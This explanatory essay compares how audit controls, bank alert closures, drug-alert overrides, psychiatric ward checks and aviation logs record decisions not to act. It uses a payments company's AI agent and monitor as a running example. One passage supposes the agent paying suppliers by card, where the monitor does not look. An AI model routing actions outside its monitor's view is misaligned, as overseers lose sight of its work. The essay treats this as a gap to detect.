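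An auditor could look for this evidence elsewhere. For a changed account number, the auditor might ask to see the supplier's letter or a record of the reviewer's call to a number already on file. These would make the approval much more convincing, particularly if the call came before the payment. Without either, the company could hardly claim that the review was effective, though their absence would not prove that the reviewer was careless.

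For the 3,800 unflagged payments, the auditor would first have to establish that anyone was watching the feed, before asking how well.

### Does more documentation produce better review?

Many people who perform management reviews think these demands have gone too far. Fogarty and colleagues based their study on 24 interviews with accounting staff at eight public companies and eight with the companies' auditors. The accounting staff complained that auditors seemed to want a record of every piece of data, discussion and thought behind a review. More detail led to more questions, which required more documentation. Many blamed the PCAOB's inspections for making auditors too cautious.

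The interviewees also thought much of this effort was misdirected. A common example was goodwill impairment, a write-down in the recorded value of businesses a company has bought. Investors often give it little attention, but auditors can spend a lot of time on the controls behind it. Staff at smaller companies said the extra work could distract them from running the business.

The objection is serious, but the study is limited evidence for it. The researchers collected interviewees' perceptions and did not measure whether better-documented reviews caught more errors. They did not interview regulators or inspectors, and their funding came from the Center for Audit Quality and a research foundation linked to an association of financial executives. Most interviewees also believed the US law requiring these controls had improved financial reporting, and their main complaint was that recent additions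 brought little further benefit.

The usual argument for documenting a review is that nobody can judge it otherwise. FEI Daily's *Auditable Management Review Controls*, published by an association of financial executives, argues that without auditable documentation, neither managers nor auditors can form an educated opinion about whether a control works, however well people operate it. This seems right, but it only shows that records help outsiders assess a review, not that they help the reviewer catch more errors.

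Some evidence suggests that the form of documentation can affect the work itself. *The effect of format and experience on internal control evaluation* reports a field experiment with 73 auditors, in which those who completed a questionnaire correctly identified more weaknesses in the design of controls than those who wrote a narrative. The paper suggests that the questions prompted auditors to use knowledge they already had. The experiment compared two kinds of paperwork, so it can't show that either is better than none, and looking for weaknesses in a control is a different task from approving payments. Still, it gives the company a reason to ask its reviewer specific questions, such as where the new account number came from, instead of providing an empty comment box.

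Perhaps the pressure for better evidence has produced better audits. Inspection results might offer a broader test of this. The PCAOB counts the inspected audits in which the firm had not obtained enough evidence to support its opinion. For the four largest firms, the share of such audits fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Bramwell (2026) reports in *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* that the regulator saw further improvement across a broad range of firms in 2025.

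However, the falling numbers are themselves negative evidence. Inspectors may be finding fewer problems because audits have improved, firms have become better at preparing files for inspection, or the inspections have become less thorough. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calls the improvement between the 2024 and 2025 inspection cycles "remarkable". Cohn's *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (2026) reports that the PCAOB's current chair, Demetrios Logothetis, plans to overhaul the inspections. Those plans came in June 2026, too late to explain the 2025 results, but they will make later figures harder to compare with earlier ones.

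Fogarty and colleagues suggest that one way to make the paperwork more useful is to document the design of a review, including its inputs, steps and criteria, so that everyone knows what the reviewer is supposed to do. The payments company could write down once how to check a changed account number, and the reviewer would then record only the source they used and the result. The study also found that business managers engaged most with a control, including its documentation, when it helped them run the business. A record of confirmed supplier accounts might help in this way, because the reviewer could use it the next time a supplier's details changed.

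Some companies in the study invited their auditors to the meetings where managers made the judgments, which reduced the documentation the managers had to produce. An auditor could similarly spend a morning watching which documents the payments reviewer opens and asking why they approve each payment. The reviewer would probably be more careful than usual while being watched, so the company would still need some record of the reviews the auditor didn't observe.

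## Logs of alerts closed without action

The payments company has no explanation on file for any of its 200 approvals. Banks have the same problem on a larger scale, and US regulators recently changed their position on how much it matters. Bank software raises an alert when a transaction looks like possible money laundering, and an analyst decides whether there is an innocent explanation. The recorded outcome, such as "closed without action" or "escalated", is the alert's disposition. An alert closed without action is one kind of non-intervention record, an entry showing that someone could have intervened and did not, whether or not it gives a reason.

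### One alert from trigger to closure

Suppose a bakery that usually takes in about $2,000 a day receives a $60,000 transfer from abroad. The bank's monitor flags it under a rule about amounts far above a customer's normal level, and the alert records the customer, the transfer and the rule. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* is the section on suspicious activity in the manual for bank examiners published by the FFIEC, a council of US bank regulators. According to that section, the bank should already have documented the rule and its threshold, and be able to explain why they suit the bank's risks.

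An analyst compares the transfer with the bank's file on the bakery, and might also search the news or have the branch call the owner. Perhaps the owner has inherited money from an aunt and can show a lawyer's letter. The analyst records the conclusion and recommends for or against filing a suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report to the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN).

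Under one of the legal grounds for filing, a bank must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if it is not the kind the customer would normally make and the bank, after examining the available facts, knows of no reasonable explanation. The analyst's explanation is therefore especially important, since the inheritance is the reason no report is necessary. A closing note that mentions the aunt and the letter records that reason, which "reviewed, not suspicious" leaves out.

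If the owner can't explain the money, the analyst sends the case to a final decision maker, who may be one person or a committee. Under the manual, banks should document the specific reason for filing or not filing, but they can choose the form. A filed report needs a narrative of what looked suspicious. The bank generally has 30 days to submit it, starting when the bank has reviewed the transaction and judged it suspicious, not when the alert fires. The bank must then keep the report and its supporting documents for five years from the filing date. An alert that the analyst closed has no filing date, so this retention rule does not cover it.

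Few people outside the bank will see a closed alert unless an examiner asks for it. Under FFIEC examination procedures, examiners follow an alert through the whole process and sample the bank's decisions, including decisions not to file, to check whether they were reasonable and adequately documented. If the bank followed its own process, examiners should not criticise it for failing to file unless the failure was significant or there is evidence of bad faith. The bank therefore mainly has to show that it followed its process, and the closing notes are much of its evidence.

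### The reversal of October 2025

FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), published jointly with four bank regulators on 9 October 2025, states that there is "no requirement or expectation" under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, or its regulations for a bank to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report. Banks that choose to document such decisions need only as much detail as their own procedures require. A short statement will probably be enough in most cases, though a complex investigation may merit more.

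Norton Rose Fulbright's *FinCEN and federal banking agencies issue clarifying FAQs on suspicious activity* calls this a reversal of longstanding guidance. FinCEN had only ever encouraged banks to document these decisions, and the new answers state that they leave existing requirements unchanged, so no rule was reversed. The answers are likely to change only what examiners ask for, and even that is not fully settled. The manual's section on suspicious activity now opens with a notice referring examiners to the new answers, but further down the manual still says that banks should document their reasons for not filing.

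The industry had complained for some time. Three weeks before the change, Hurley (2025) told a conference of compliance specialists that "every hour spent documenting a non-SAR is an hour not spent protecting Americans" (*Remarks by Under Secretary for Terrorism and Financial Intelligence John K. Hurley*). According to JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*, written by the law firm WilmerHale, enforcement lawyers sometimes second-guessed decisions that a bank had not exhaustively justified, so banks protected themselves by writing long notes that were of little benefit to law enforcement.

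A bank that closed 100,000 alerts a year and spent ten minutes documenting each one would need about eight full-time analysts just to write the notes. If each note took one minute, the work would take less than one full-time analyst.

Hurley's trade-off holds only if banks use the saved hours to look for crime. Hurley seemed aware of this and asked the same audience how to keep chief executives from pocketing the savings. Hurley also proposed judging banks partly by how rarely they miss activity they should have caught. Filed reports alone can't show this, because the misses are among the closed alerts and the transactions that never raised one. Someone would have to review the closed alerts, which is much easier if the analysts left notes.

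Several advisers told banks to keep some record anyway. K&L Gates' *New FinCEN FAQs Clarify Certain SAR Filing Requirements* (2025) calls this prudent because a record shows examiners that the bank considered the facts. Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN And Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs On Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025) says a record made at the time is valuable if a regulator later challenges the decision. WilmerHale mentions using the notes for quality assurance, which means checking the work of the bank's own analysts.

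The accounting firm Wipfli is the most sceptical about the new position. Its *New SAR guidance* notes that past enforcement actions specifically required banks to improve this documentation, and that the examination procedures still include checking it. It also warns against vague entries such as "No SAR needed". These firms sell compliance advice, so they have some interest in urging caution, but Wipfli describes the procedures accurately.

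Regulators have since moved further in the banks' favour. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) summarises a rule proposed in April 2026, under which examiners and auditors should not substitute their own subjective judgment for a bank's. If a bank has set up a proper programme, FinCEN would generally take enforcement action only over a significant or systemic failure to carry it out. The Federal Reserve proposed a similar rule in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). If regulators adopt these rules, one badly explained closure will rarely lead to enforcement action, but a pattern of them still could.

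### Poor reasons for closing an alert

In August 2026, FinCEN fined the US brokerage UBS Financial Services $125 million. Brokerages, like banks, must monitor transactions and report suspicious ones. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) covers failures between 2019 and mid-2023, which the firm admitted. The order describes several alerts that the firm closed for poor reasons, though the fine was not for failing to document decisions.

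The firm's file described one customer as a professor living in the United States and rated him low-risk, but he had moved to Russia in 2013 to join a technical university. Two transfers from his Russian bank account raised alerts, and the firm closed both without further investigation because public reports linked him to the university. The link was real and helped explain the transfers, but it also showed that the firm's file was badly out of date, and the firm did not follow this up until 2022. An auditor who read only the closing reason might have found it satisfactory, because seeing the problem requires comparing that reason with the customer's file.

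In another case, an alert was escalated mainly because nobody knew who had sent certain wire transfers to a Venezuelan financial institution's account. The investigator asked the branch, which never replied. The alert was part of a review of transactions that earlier checks had missed, and the firm completed that review without filing any reports.

The firm also closed some alerts as "generated in error" or "not in scope of the manual control". Staff at the time used a hand-built report to monitor foreign-currency wires through commodities accounts, and it sometimes picked up wires from other kinds of account by mistake. The reasons given were accurate, because those wires were outside the report's scope. But nobody checked whether another system was monitoring them properly, and none was. If someone had asked why the same reason kept appearing, the firm might have found the gap years earlier.

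These closing notes gave the regulator evidence against the firm, although the advisers present such notes as protection for the bank. Writing nothing, as the 2025 answers allow, would leave the underlying failures in place and make them harder for the bank's own staff to find, even if a cautious bank might think it safer.

### Overridden warnings in hospitals

When a doctor orders a drug, hospital software may warn that the patient is allergic to it or that it interacts with another medicine. The doctor can cancel the order or override the warning, and may have to give a reason for overriding it. Overriding here lets the action go ahead, unlike in the AI Act, so it is more like approving a flagged payment.

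*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites override rates above 90% for medication alerts. It also cites research linking alert software to reductions of up to 81% in hospital medication errors, so the warnings can be valuable even though doctors dismiss so many. False alarms can cause much the same fatigue as repeated approval requests, leading doctors to dismiss correct warnings too.

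Override rates differ widely between alerts and between specialties. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined 2,361 alerts from 2020 to 2024. The alerts concerned common painkillers, such as ibuprofen, ordered for patients whose genes may make them slow to break down some of these drugs. Prescribers overrode 882 alerts, or 37%. They overrode 3 of 75 in emergency medicine and 523 of 1,008 in family and internal medicine.

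An override rate does not show how many overrides were right. A doctor who overrides nine warnings in ten may be careless, or those warnings may be wrong. The painkiller study offers some indirect evidence that prescribers were not just dismissing alerts automatically. They overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had already had a drug of this type, but only 4% of alerts for other patients. They also overrode fewer alerts for patients with the more serious genetic result, 30% compared with 39%. A doctor might reasonably think that a patient who has taken ibuprofen without trouble can take it again, but a patient who tolerated it for three days may still be harmed by taking it for three months. Someone would therefore have to read each patient's chart to judge the override.

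Some overrides are right because the alert should never have appeared. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to verify a new patient's home medicines. It fires by mistake if the physician starts the process before the pharmacist has finished their part. Another version fires when a doctor from an outpatient clinic just opens the record. An auditor can learn almost nothing about a doctor's care from these overrides. The software needs fixing, and a hospital is more likely to fix it if doctors can report that an alert was wrong.

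### Codes, comments and blank fields

An alert system can offer a fixed list of reasons, provide an empty text box, or collect no reason at all. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* shows how a list and free text differ in practice. The alert prompted primary care doctors to treat high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease, rather than warning them about drug safety. It fired 1,243 times, and doctors overrode it 742 times, choosing a reason from a list each time.

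| Reason chosen | Overrides | Share of overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Will repeat the blood pressure measurement | 283 | 38% |
| Will review chart | 188 | 25% |
| Will discuss with patient | 179 | 24% |
| Will order different dose | 11 | 1% |
| Other | 81 | 11% |

Three phrases account for 88% of the overrides. This does not prove that the doctors were careless, since repeating the measurement is a sensible response to one high reading. But the phrases describe what the doctor will do next, and an auditor can't tell from the log alone whether the doctor did it. The auditor could check whether the measurement was repeated by looking for a second reading in the chart. "Will review chart" is an odd reason for an override, because it suggests that the doctor dismissed the advice before looking at the information needed to judge it.

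The doctors also entered 98 free-text comments. Common themes were that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug, that another physician was responsible, that the doctor disagreed with the advice, and that the alert disrupted their work. None of these had its own entry on the list. Intolerance matters most for judging an override, because it is a good reason for a patient not to take a drug. The hospital would have missed this reason if it had counted only the codes.

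A preselected reason code is worse than a short list of codes to choose from. If the payments system requires a reason for each approval and fills in "Reviewed, no concerns" by default, the company could have 200 identical entries after four weeks. It could then report that every approval had a documented reason, even though the software wrote all of them.

A blank field would at least be less misleading, because an auditor would see that the explanation was missing. Leaving it blank also takes the reviewer no time, but a colleague who took over the job would have to start from scratch.

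Free text can record facts that nobody anticipated when writing the list of codes, but it takes longer to write and is harder to count. It can also be as uninformative as a code if an analyst pastes "No SAR needed" into a thousand alerts.

As a record, the most useful entry is probably a short one containing a fact that someone else can check. US regulators now consider a short statement sufficient in most cases, and an entry such as "Inheritance, lawyer's letter on file" also identifies a document that an examiner can ask for. For a flagged payment, the reviewer could write "new account confirmed by phone, 3 March", which an auditor could compare with the phone records. The codes could still be used for counting, provided that none is preselected and the list includes an option for a faulty alert.

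### Transactions that never raised an alert

Even perfect closing notes cover only the events that raised an alert. The log records how many alerts there were, but not how many of all the system's actions were faulty, and both numbers matter for judging how well the oversight works.

Suppose that in another month, the agent sent 4,000 payments, of which 20 were faulty. The monitor flagged five of the faulty payments and 195 good ones, and the reviewer stopped the five and approved the 195. The log of alerts would show no mistakes, but the monitor and the reviewer together would have caught only 25% of the faulty payments. The other 15 would not appear in the log.

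The company could also improve the log while weakening oversight. If it raised the monitor's thresholds so that only 20 payments a week needed approval, the reviewer would have more time for each and could write better notes, but more faulty payments might go through without anyone examining them. The FFIEC addresses this risk in its procedures by warning banks not to set the volume of alerts solely to suit their existing staff. Hospitals have the same problem, because switching off a warning that staff often override lowers the override rate whether or not the warning was useful.

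At UBS, some transactions never reached the firm's monitoring system. According to FinCEN, UBS failed to properly monitor more than 61,500 foreign-currency wires, worth more than $10.5 billion, over more than four years. The firm introduced a new automated system in March 2021 to fix known gaps, but connected it to an incomplete data feed. When it examined one month of wires in early 2022, it found that more than 5% had never entered the system and about another 12% lacked some information about the other party.

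Some causes were mundane. Staff changed a label on certain wires from "FX RECEIVED" to "FX RCVD", and the wires with the new label no longer went to the monitor. In an earlier report, faulty code undercounted the value of wires for about two years, so hundreds of transactions that should have raised alerts did not. The firm's monthly reports on the new system's performance revealed no problems. Nobody was responsible for tracing the data all the way back to its source, and the system had no queue for wires it could not process.

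An analyst at the firm could have investigated every alert carefully and written an excellent note on each without discovering any of this. The payments company could have a similar gap if the agent learned to pay some suppliers by company card while the monitor checked only bank transfers. As a simple precaution, the company could count the payments on its bank and card statements each week and compare the total with the number the monitor received. If the statements showed 1,000 payments and the monitor had received 940, someone would need to identify the 60 it missed.

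Matching totals would show that the monitor received every payment, but not that it flagged the right ones. To check that, someone has to look at payments that raised no alert. Bank examiners do something similar when they choose customer accounts themselves, look for unusual activity, and check whether the bank's system had detected it.

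## Medical and aviation records of not acting

A bank analyst who closes an alert usually doesn't return to it. Doctors and airlines more often leave a known problem alone for a limited time and then check it again. Their best records therefore also state how long the decision not to act remains valid, though their worst are no more informative than the payments company's log.

### Watchful waiting

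Watchful waiting means monitoring a condition instead of treating it straight away. Suppose a scan shows a 7 mm spot on a patient's lung. Most spots of this size are harmless, and taking a tissue sample can injure the lung, so the doctor decides to wait. A good note records the finding, the reason for waiting, the sign that would change the plan (such as growth) and the date of the next scan, perhaps in six months.

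Another doctor can check each part of this note by measuring the spot on the original scan, judging whether the reason was sensible, and comparing the next scan with the first. The date also helps reveal a missed scan, which a note that said only "spot seen, no action" would not. If the patient still has no second scan after eight months, somebody has probably forgotten about it, and a clinic that keeps a list of due dates can find out.

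The payments reviewer could write a similar note. Suppose a supplier confirms a new bank account by phone and promises to send a signed letter. The reviewer might approve a €300 payment because the possible loss is small, and add that the agent must not make further payments to that account if the letter has not arrived by 14 March.

### Charting by exception

To save time, nurses can chart by exception, writing a note only when something departs from normal. A blank then means the patient was fine, provided the nurse looked and knew what counted as a departure.

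A Puerto Rico hospital had to defend such blanks in court. Stahl (1994) recounts in *Lama v. Borras* that Roberto Romero Lama had a second back operation there on 15 May 1986. A nurse noted a very bloody bandage on 17 May, and over the next two days Romero had pain at the incision and soiled the bandage again. On the night of 20 May he screamed in pain. The next day a doctor diagnosed an infection between the discs of his spine, which kept him in hospital for several more months.

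The nurses regularly recorded figures such as his temperature, but hospital policy was to describe his condition only when something important changed. One former nurse testified that, under this policy, she would not report a patient's pain if she gave nothing stronger than an aspirin-type drug. A blank could therefore mean either that the patient had no pain or that the nurse thought the pain unimportant.

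The hospital argued that nobody could be certain its nurses had seen a telling symptom and failed to record it. The appeals court rejected this argument, holding that the jury could reasonably infer that gaps in the notes had deprived doctors of the continuous warning signs most likely to make them act early. It upheld a $600,000 verdict against the hospital and the surgeon, whom the jury had found negligent on other grounds.

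The case does not make charting by exception negligent everywhere. A local regulation required descriptive notes on every shift, and the hospital did not dispute breaking it. The trial judge also thought the case against the hospital was far from the strongest. But any hospital that charts by exception faces the same problem, because a blank entry is useful in court only if other evidence shows that somebody checked the patient. A hospital can reduce the problem by defining normal findings in writing and having the nurse sign each shift to confirm a check against them. The payments company has neither a written definition of normal nor a signed check for the 3,800 payments that passed on the live feed.

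### Complaints that a manufacturer does not investigate

US rules require medical device manufacturers to record why they did not investigate a complaint. AABB's *FDA Implements Quality Management System Regulation for Medical Devices* (2026) reports that new Food and Drug Administration (FDA) quality rules incorporating the international standard ISO 13485 took effect in February 2026. Under the current eCFR text, *§ 820.35 Control of records*, a manufacturer need not investigate a complaint about a possible device failure if it has already investigated a similar one, but it must keep a record justifying the decision. ISO 13485 is broader and requires a documented justification for any complaint that the manufacturer does not investigate.

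Suppose a hospital complains that an infusion pump stopped without warning, and the manufacturer traces the fault to a cracked battery connector. If a second hospital reports the same problem, the manufacturer can cite the first investigation as its reason for not opening another. That justification may be wrong, since a software fault could also stop a pump without warning, but it is specific enough for an inspector to check by comparing the two complaints.

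The new section, § 820.35, is weaker than the old rule in one respect. It no longer requires the manufacturer to record the name of the person responsible for deciding not to investigate, which the old rule did until February 2026. The manufacturer must record details such as the date of the complaint and the device's identification number only for complaints that it must report to the FDA, must investigate or chooses to investigate. The record of any other complaint could be much thinner. The section also sets no limit on how long a manufacturer can rely on an old investigation, so one finding about a battery connector could justify closing complaints for years.

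### Recommending that a trial continue

A data monitoring committee is a group of experts who regularly review the results of a clinical trial while it is running. According to Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), the committee recommends that the sponsor continue, modify or stop the trial, though US regulations rarely require a trial to have such a committee. Many committees recommend "continue unchanged" at meeting after meeting. On its own, that recommendation is about as informative as "reviewed, no concerns", but it can be much more informative when stopping boundaries were fixed in advance.

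*A randomized control trial to compare mortality* tested whether removing white cells from donated blood reduced deaths among cancer patients in Uganda. A board of three outside experts was to review the data twice, after 50% and 75% of the information was in. At each review, the boundaries applied to Z, the difference between the two groups divided by the typical size of a difference due to chance. The table omits the sign of Z, which shows only which group did better.

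| Share of information | Little hope of finding a difference | Continue | Clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Z below 0.33 | Z from 0.33 to 2.96 | Z above 2.96 |
| 75% | Z below 1.29 | Z from 1.29 to 2.36 | Z above 2.36 |

Suppose the first look covered 100 patients in each group, and 30 of those who received ordinary blood had died. If 20 patients in the other group had died, the death rates would differ by 10 percentage points. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 6 points, so Z would be about 1.6 and the board would recommend continuing. With only 12 deaths in the other group, Z would be about 3.1, which is strong enough evidence to stop the trial. With 29 deaths, Z would be about 0.16, and it would have little prospect of showing a benefit.

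A reader who never sees the number of deaths can therefore still rule out two of these three results from the word "continue" at the first look. The reader can rule out more at the second look because the range is narrower. A Z of 1 would have let the trial continue at the halfway point but not at 75%.

The upper boundary is stricter at the first look because each extra look increases the risk of a false positive. If a trial of a useless treatment used the ordinary 5% threshold at two equally spaced looks, its risk of a false positive would rise to about 8%.

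The recommendation is less informative if the committee can ignore the boundaries. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on what trial protocols should contain, quotes a protocol that lets the study continue even after the result crosses a boundary. This can be sensible, since the committee may know something the formula leaves out. But readers could then no longer tell from "continue" which side of the boundary the result was on, so the committee should explain any decision to continue after a boundary is crossed.

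Many of a board's other judgments have no numerical boundary. The board in *The NICU Antibiotics and Outcomes (NANO) trial* may also recommend stopping because of improper data handling or failure to recruit enough patients. Readers have to rely on the board's word for these judgments. A recommendation to continue can also come with a change. In *Impact on postpartum hemorrhage of prophylactic administration of oxytocin 10 IU*, a trial in Ghana, the board looked at the data after about 47% of planned recruitment and recommended enrolling as many more women as resources allowed.

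The payments company could set its own boundary before the month begins, for instance by agreeing to pause the agent if suppliers report more than three misdirected payments in a week. A manager who then wrote "continue" would be confirming that suppliers had reported no more than three that week, and anyone could check this against the suppliers' emails.

### Timed checks on psychiatric wards

Staff on psychiatric wards check patients at set intervals to make sure they are safe, and usually find nothing that requires action. East London NHS Foundation Trust (2025), which runs several psychiatric hospitals, lists levels of closer observation that range from a check every 15 minutes to staying within arm's length of the patient. Staff should record each check, but several inquests (public inquiries into deaths) have found records of checks that nobody made.

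Naqshbandi (2024), in *Mahamoud Ali*, describes a patient whom staff at an East London NHS Foundation Trust hospital had to check every 15 minutes. At about 17:40 on 21 August 2020, a nurse noticed that the entries for 17:00, 17:15 and 17:30 were missing. She filled them in as if she had made the checks, recording that Ali was asleep. At around 18:00, staff found him unresponsive on the floor, and he died five days later. The inquest jury concluded that his death was an accident. The trust noted in its *Regulation 28 Response* (2024) that the death followed falls before he reached the ward, and that the jury did not find that the false entries had contributed.

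The board was accurate until 17:40, when the nurse filled in its three blanks with reassuring entries. Before then, any doctor could have seen from the blanks that nobody had recorded a check for at least 40 minutes.

East London NHS Foundation Trust told the coroner about 11 later deaths in which staff might have recorded checks they had not made. According to its *Falsification of observation records* (2026), a member of its legal team counted the investigation reports on inpatient deaths that identified false or possibly false entries. Some of these entries may have been honest mistakes, and the trust does not know whether it has more false entries than other trusts or is better at finding them. The count also covers only deaths that led to an inquest. If a patient wakes up well, nobody has much reason to check that night's entries against the camera footage, so the true number of false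 entries could be far higher.

A more recent case shows that a record can have the right number of checks and still be wrong. *Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (Hassell, 2026) examines the record of Najib Naagi, whom staff at another London trust had to check every hour, on the half hour. A support worker recorded checks at 4:30, 5:30 and 6:30, but the ward's cameras showed her looking into his room at 4:48 and 6:18, an hour and a half apart. The trust's solicitor argued that she had looked in again at 6:36, so the number of recorded checks was correct. The coroner rejected this argument and said the false times cast doubt on the rest of the record, including the entries for other patients. Naagi died of natural causes, but without the inquest, his record would have shown that all three checks were done.

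A false entry can also mislead the next person on duty. BBC's *Staff skipped checks and said a vulnerable young woman was safe* reports on Cerys Lupton-Jones, a 22-year-old patient in Manchester who had tried to take her own life earlier that afternoon. A support worker recorded seeing her in a corridor at 15:00, when she was alone behind a closed door. A colleague took over without a spoken handover, looked for her when the next check was due at 15:15, and found her four minutes later. She died in hospital. The coroner found that neglect had contributed to her death, but he criticised much more than the false entry, including the failure to stay with her after the earlier attempt. The support worker said other staff had shown him how to fill in an entry every 15 minutes whether or not he had checked at that time.

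Electronic records do not prevent false entries. According to West Bridgford Wire's *CQC report*, staff at a Nottingham hospital twice logged checks electronically that they had not made, and cameras again revealed it. Software can record when somebody typed an entry, but another source is needed to establish whether that person visited the patient.

People sometimes make false entries without trying to hide anything. In *Manifestations and Potential Consequences of Information Distortion in Electronic Nursing Records*, a critical care nurse admitted filling in an hourly reading from other hours' readings when the ward was busy and the patient seemed fine. The filled-in reading is a guess, and it is probably right most of the time. But hourly readings are meant to catch the hour when the patient gets worse, and a nurse who copies earlier figures will miss it.

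East London has tried several remedies. Staff can now report a missed check under its own category in the incident system instead of inventing an entry. The trust has also referred 12 staff to the nursing regulator since 2022 over false observation records. Another method, called board relay, requires the person doing the checks to hand the board directly to a colleague without ever putting it down. *Multidisciplinary approach to reducing falls for people with dementia* credits this with reducing missed checks on a range of wards, but one ward for older patients abandoned it because staff needed both hands free to help people.

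East London NHS Foundation Trust's *Improving therapeutic engagement and observations on inpatient mental health wards* reports that recorded completion of intermittent checks rose by 1.9%. That figure is hard to interpret because a false entry can make a missed check look complete, so more honest recording could lower a ward's completion rate. *From Observation to Engagement* (McAllister, 2026) describes a different approach that the trust began in April 2025, a programme that aims to safely remove unnecessary intermittent checks and have staff spend time engaging with patients.

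### Flying with a known defect

Airliners often fly with something broken. An airline's minimum equipment list, which its regulator approves, sets out which items may be out of order and under what conditions. Any item that matters for safe flight and is not on the list has to work.

Suppose one of an aircraft's two air-conditioning units fails, and the list allows flights with one unit for up to ten days if the aircraft stays below a certain altitude. The crew writes the fault in the aircraft's technical log. A mechanic finds the item on the list, does any work needed to make the broken unit safe and labels its switch in the cockpit. The mechanic then signs an entry that defers the repair, cites the item on the list and gives the repair deadline. Each later crew reads the entry before departure and plans a route below the altitude limit. The captain can still refuse the aircraft, for example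 if a second defect makes the first more serious.

In the United States, most items on the list have a repair deadline of 3, 10 or 120 days, not counting the day someone recorded the fault. After that, the aircraft may not fly until the airline repairs the item or obtains an extension under rules agreed with the regulator.

The deadline makes this record stronger than a doctor's note. An airline that forgets a repair loses its permission to fly the plane when the deadline passes, whereas a patient whose clinic forgets a second scan just goes on waiting. The payments company could likewise have its system block further payments to a supplier's new bank account after 14 March unless someone had recorded the letter's arrival, so the reviewer would not have to remember to stop them.

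### Routine entries by controllers and crews

Air traffic control facilities keep a daily log, even for uneventful shifts. In the United States, the first entry of the day gives the name of the person responsible for the watch and lists any problems carried over from the day before. After completing the watch checklist, which covers items such as the recording equipment, staff enter a short code and note any exceptions. This resembles charting by exception, but the log also includes the name of the person on watch and a code that refers to a written list of checks. Like the ward records, the log is reliable only if the person did the checks.

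Pilots on long flights make a more informative entry. At regular points along the route, the crew compares the remaining fuel with the planned amount and records the figure. If the plan predicts 14.2 tonnes and the gauges show 14.0, the crew can carry on, and the entry shows both figures. At 12.5 tonnes, they would have to consider a leak or a change of destination.

A fuel figure is harder to fake than a tick. A pilot who missed a check could make up a plausible number afterwards, but an investigator could compare it with data from the aircraft's recorder. Similarly, an account number that the payments reviewer has to copy from the supplier's contract is harder to fake than a click.

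### The radio silence of Flight 188

On 21 October 2009, Northwest Airlines Flight 188 flew past its destination, Minneapolis, at 37,000 feet while its two pilots talked about their work schedules. The plane had been out of radio contact for about an hour and 17 minutes. It landed safely with 144 passengers. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* reconstructs what the pilots missed and why controllers took so long to react.

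At 18:57 a controller in Denver told the crew to switch to a new radio frequency. The first officer repeated the frequency correctly but apparently never finished changing it, probably because the captain was out of the cockpit and dinner was arriving. After the captain returned, the pilots began discussing a new scheduling system and opened their laptops. They missed eight text messages from the airline, which flashed on a screen without a sound, and at least nine alerts about the aircraft's position. They noticed the problem only when a flight attendant called to ask about their arrival.

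The silence looked normal to controllers, who told investigators that airliners dropped out of radio contact several times a shift, usually briefly, and that crews often failed to acknowledge a change of frequency. The aircraft crossed two Denver sectors without checking in. Both sectors changed controllers during that time, and neither handover briefing mentioned that nobody had heard from it. One of the new controllers called the flight, got no answer and assumed that a colleague had already passed it on to the next frequency. At about 19:24, almost half an hour after the flight's last transmission, the next sector's controller realised that it was out of contact.

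The controllers' handbook already required them to consider an aircraft possibly suspicious if radio contact was lost and not restored within five minutes. But this limit was of little use without a record of when contact was lost. Handovers between sectors were electronic, and no national procedure required controllers to mark that they had told an aircraft to change frequency or that it had checked in. Paper flight strips had given them a place to record this. The radar display showed Flight 188 passing smoothly from one sector to the next, even though controllers had lost radio contact with its crew.

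Later notes were not passed on reliably either. A manager standing in at Minneapolis wrote on a notepad that the flight was out of contact, then handed back to the duty manager about five minutes later without using the briefing checklist. The duty manager said she learned of the problem only when a supervisor raised it again. She later worked out that the flight had entered her centre's airspace about 20 minutes before anyone told her.

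The surviving records document the silence itself well. The flight data recorder showed that nobody pressed a microphone button between 18:57 and 20:12, so the pilots had not been calling on the wrong frequency. The FAA's *Northwest Airlines Flight 188* provides transcripts from each controller's position, which show who called the aircraft and when. The messaging system could confirm that a text had reached the aircraft, but not that a pilot had read it.

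None of this explained why the pilots were silent. The radio record would have been the same if they had been asleep, ill or busy. The cockpit voice recorder did not settle the question because it held only the last 30 minutes, and the surviving recording began on the final approach to Minneapolis. FlightGlobal reports that 17 of the 30 minutes were missing because the aircraft was powered up three more times that night. The full 30 minutes would not have helped either. FlightGlobal puts the engine shutdown at 21:20, so the recording would have started at about 20:50, more than half an hour after the crew regained contact. The account of the laptops and the conversation therefore rests largely on the pilots' own statements.

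Investigators were still able to find out what the pilots would have seen by flying the same route in a simulator and noting when each alert appeared and whether it made a sound. The payments company could similarly replay the approval screen for a disputed payment. If the screen had shown only the supplier's name and the amount, the reviewer could not have noticed a changed account number. A red warning on the screen would be evidence that the reviewer was inattentive, but not proof.

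### What the stronger records have in common

The most useful of these records have a trigger that requires an entry, a limit on what may go without action, an expiry date or time, and the name of the person responsible for the decision. Four of the seven records in the table have all four features.

| Record | Trigger | Limit | Expiry | Named person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watchful-waiting note | A finding | The sign that would change the plan | Date of the next check | The doctor |
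| Blank under charting by exception | None | The nurse's idea of an important change | None | Often unclear |
| Uninvestigated device complaint | The complaint | It must resemble one already investigated | None | Not required by § 820.35 |
| Recommendation to continue a trial | A planned look at the data | The stopping boundaries | The next look | The committee's members |
| Psychiatric ward check | The clock | The patient must be safe | The next check | The staff member |
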